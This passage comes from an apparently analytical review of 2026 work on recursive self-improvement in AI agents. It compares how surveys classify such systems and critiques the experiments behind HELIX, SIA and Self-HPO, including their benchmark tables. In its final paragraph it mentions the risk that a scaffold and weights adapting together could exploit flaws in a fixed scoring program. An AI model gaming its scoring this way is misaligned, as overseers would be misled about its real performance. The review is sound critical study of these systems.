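*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* explicitly rejects the requirement that weights must change. It defines "recursive self-design" by four conditions:

1. The target is an AI system whose code, prompts, tools or workflow are open to inspection and change.
2. An AI-driven process proposes the changes, not people or random mutation.
3. Results on an external task or score influence which versions survive.
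4. Surviving versions can serve as starting points for later rounds.

The paper rates the DGM as fully meeting all four conditions and calls it the closest match. It rates Gödel Agent as a partial match on all four, and STOP as a partial match on the first and last. It doesn't rate SICA.

These four conditions are easier to meet than the criterion of meta-level change, because none of them requires the designer to change. In the DGM's fixed-designer control, the designer is always the first agent. It edits later versions, tests guide the selection, and the survivors become parents, so the control meets all four conditions.

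Some of the ratings are also questionable. STOP loses marks on the first condition because its model's weights are fixed, but the DGM's are fixed too. The paper credits the DGM's agents with analysing their own logs and proposing their own changes, although o1 did both using a prompt that no agent could edit. It repeats the DGM's published scores and treats the controls as evidence that self-improvement matters, without mentioning that each control ran only once. It includes no reruns of the systems and no model results for its own small test protocol. However, its conclusion is suitably modest, treating the DGM as evidence that the approach is feasible, not that it amounts to full recursive self-improvement.

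### How the surveys classify the systems

Most of the 2026 surveys sort systems by which part changes and don't treat weights as a special case. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* separates systems that learn by changing their own state from those that only use more computation on a task. It counts prompts, external memory and parts of the network as state, so a system can learn in this sense while its weights stay fixed.

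*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) ranks systems by whether they change an answer within one task, a part of the agent that they reuse across tasks, or the mechanism that generates later changes. It puts STOP and Hyperagents at the highest level, where that mechanism changes, but notes that STOP's model stays fixed. It ranks the DGM below STOP because it describes the DGM as a search through modified agent programs. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* ranks the DGM above STOP. Both rankings are defensible, because STOP improves the mechanism that generates changes, while the DGM can edit much more of a working agent.

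In their survey, Ren and colleagues define an agent as a pair $(\theta, \Sigma)$ of weights and scaffold. A lasting change to either counts as self-improvement if the agent's own activity produced it. The process becomes self-referential when the agent improves a stored skill that it uses to edit itself. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) classifies methods along nine dimensions, one of which is which part changes.

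In these classifications, changing the weights isn't enough for recursion. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* treats a robot getting better at grasping as ordinary learning. The robot changes its improvement process if it detects that it lacks experience of objects slipping, revises how it gathers experience, and reuses that revision in later training. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) counts neural architecture search, in which a program designs new networks, as only weak recursive self-improvement because the search procedure stays the same.

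These surveys are useful for comparing designs, but they rely mainly on the original papers' descriptions. A system at the highest level can change its improvement process, though the changed process may not work any better.

### HELIX: a plan to train the model

Three projects from 2026 aim to change weights and scaffold together, which would answer the objection. In *HELIX*, Fan and Huang (2026) propose a cycle of building scaffolds for a model, training the model on the results, and rebuilding the scaffolds to suit the trained model. They produced 438 training records but did not train a model on them.

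The gains from new scaffolds are also small. Fan and Huang combined parts of four open-source agents into 64 new scaffolds and ran each once on 100 programming tasks. Twenty-three of the scaffolds solved no tasks, and the best solved 52, compared with 50 for the existing agent Pi. With so many candidates, luck could easily produce a lead that small.

Together, the 65 scaffolds solved 79 tasks, which Fan and Huang present as 58% more coverage than Pi. But Pi solved 72 on its own with ten attempts at each task, so much of the extra coverage probably came from extra attempts. The candidates also came from a fixed list of combinations, so the experiment had no designer that could improve.

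### SIA: a trained task agent and a fixed designer

Hebbar and colleagues did train a model in their system, SIA. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b does the tasks. A separate designer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, decides whether to edit the scaffold or train the task model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The training adjusts a small set of added weights. In all three experiments, the designer edited the scaffold until progress stalled and then switched to training.

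| Task | Start | Scaffold edits only | Scaffold edits and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing criminal charges (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Speeding up a graphics-processor program (microseconds, lower is better) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Cleaning up gene-activity data (score out of 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Hebbar and colleagues report a twelvefold speed-up but no scaffold-only run with the same computing budget. Training generates many more candidate programs, and some of the gain may come from this wider search. The legal result has a more serious problem because, according to the paper, the attempts used for training ran against the test cases, so 70.1% isn't a held-out score.

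Hebbar and colleagues conclude that training gives the model knowledge that no scaffold edit can supply. Their third task is a poor example of this. The improvement came with two lines of code that round the estimated counts to non-negative whole numbers, and a person could have put that instruction in a prompt.

SIA changes weights, but the trained model never becomes the designer, so SIA fails the criterion of meta-level change. STOP meets that criterion even though its weights are fixed. Hebbar and colleagues leave for future work a "genuinely recursive structure", in which the designer would also learn to choose better updates.

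### Self-HPO: the trained model becomes the designer

Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization*, come closest to answering the objection. Their system, Self-HPO, uses one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as both task solver and designer. In each round:

1. The model studies its failed attempts and proposes six revisions of the scaffold.
2. The system keeps the one that solves the most search tasks, if it beats the current scaffold.
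3. The model trains inside that scaffold by reinforcement learning.
4. The trained model becomes the designer for the next round, which concentrates on tasks that it never solved during training.

Wei and colleagues ran two rounds, starting from mini-SWE-agent, and compared the result with systems that changed only the weights or only the scaffold. They also tried a stronger outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, as the designer. Each score is the average of three evaluation runs.

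| What changes | Designer | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 61.0% | 54.2% | 58.3% | 57.8% |
| Scaffold | Original Qwen | 65.2% | 54.3% | 60.7% | 60.1% |
| Weights | None | 67.5% | 56.3% | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| Both | Qwen as it trains | 69.5% | 59.7% | 65.2% | 64.8% |
| Scaffold | Opus 4.8 | 69.1% | 56.5% | 64.8% | 63.5% |
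| Both | Opus 4.8 | 71.6% | 61.4% | 66.0% | 66.3% |

Changing both parts worked better than changing either alone. The gains carried over to other programming languages, although the search and training used only Python projects. The share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved at least once in eight attempts also rose from 80.0% to 84.8%, so the system solved some new problems rather than only solving the same ones more reliably.

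In both scaffold-only rows, the same frozen Qwen model solves the tasks, but its average score rose by 2.3 points when it designed its own scaffold and by 5.7 when Opus designed it. With its own scaffold, Qwen evidently hadn't reached the limit of its fixed weights, and a better design could still raise its score.

The results don't establish that training made Qwen a better designer. On SWE-bench Verified, the model from the end of the first round scored 61.7% in the original scaffold, 67.8% in the scaffold designed by the untrained model, and 68.6% in the scaffold it then designed itself. The trained designer added only 0.8 points, less than the variation between evaluation runs. These scores don't compare the two designers fairly, because the trained designer started from a better scaffold and the model had trained inside the untrained designer's scaffold. A swap test would have the original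 and trained models revise the same scaffold for the same task agent.

Self-HPO partly meets the criterion of meta-level change. Training alters the model that designs later scaffolds, but the method of proposing and selecting them stays fixed. People also chose the training algorithm, the 2,484 training tasks and the tests that decide whether a solution is correct. SIA's designer has slightly more control because it can choose between training algorithms, but people still provide the task and the scoring. Hebbar and colleagues warn that when scaffold and weights both adapt to one fixed scoring program, they can come to exploit its flaws together. Both systems answer the objection about fixed weights by training the model, but like the five earlier systems, they pursue goals that people set, so each at most partly meets the autonomy criterion.
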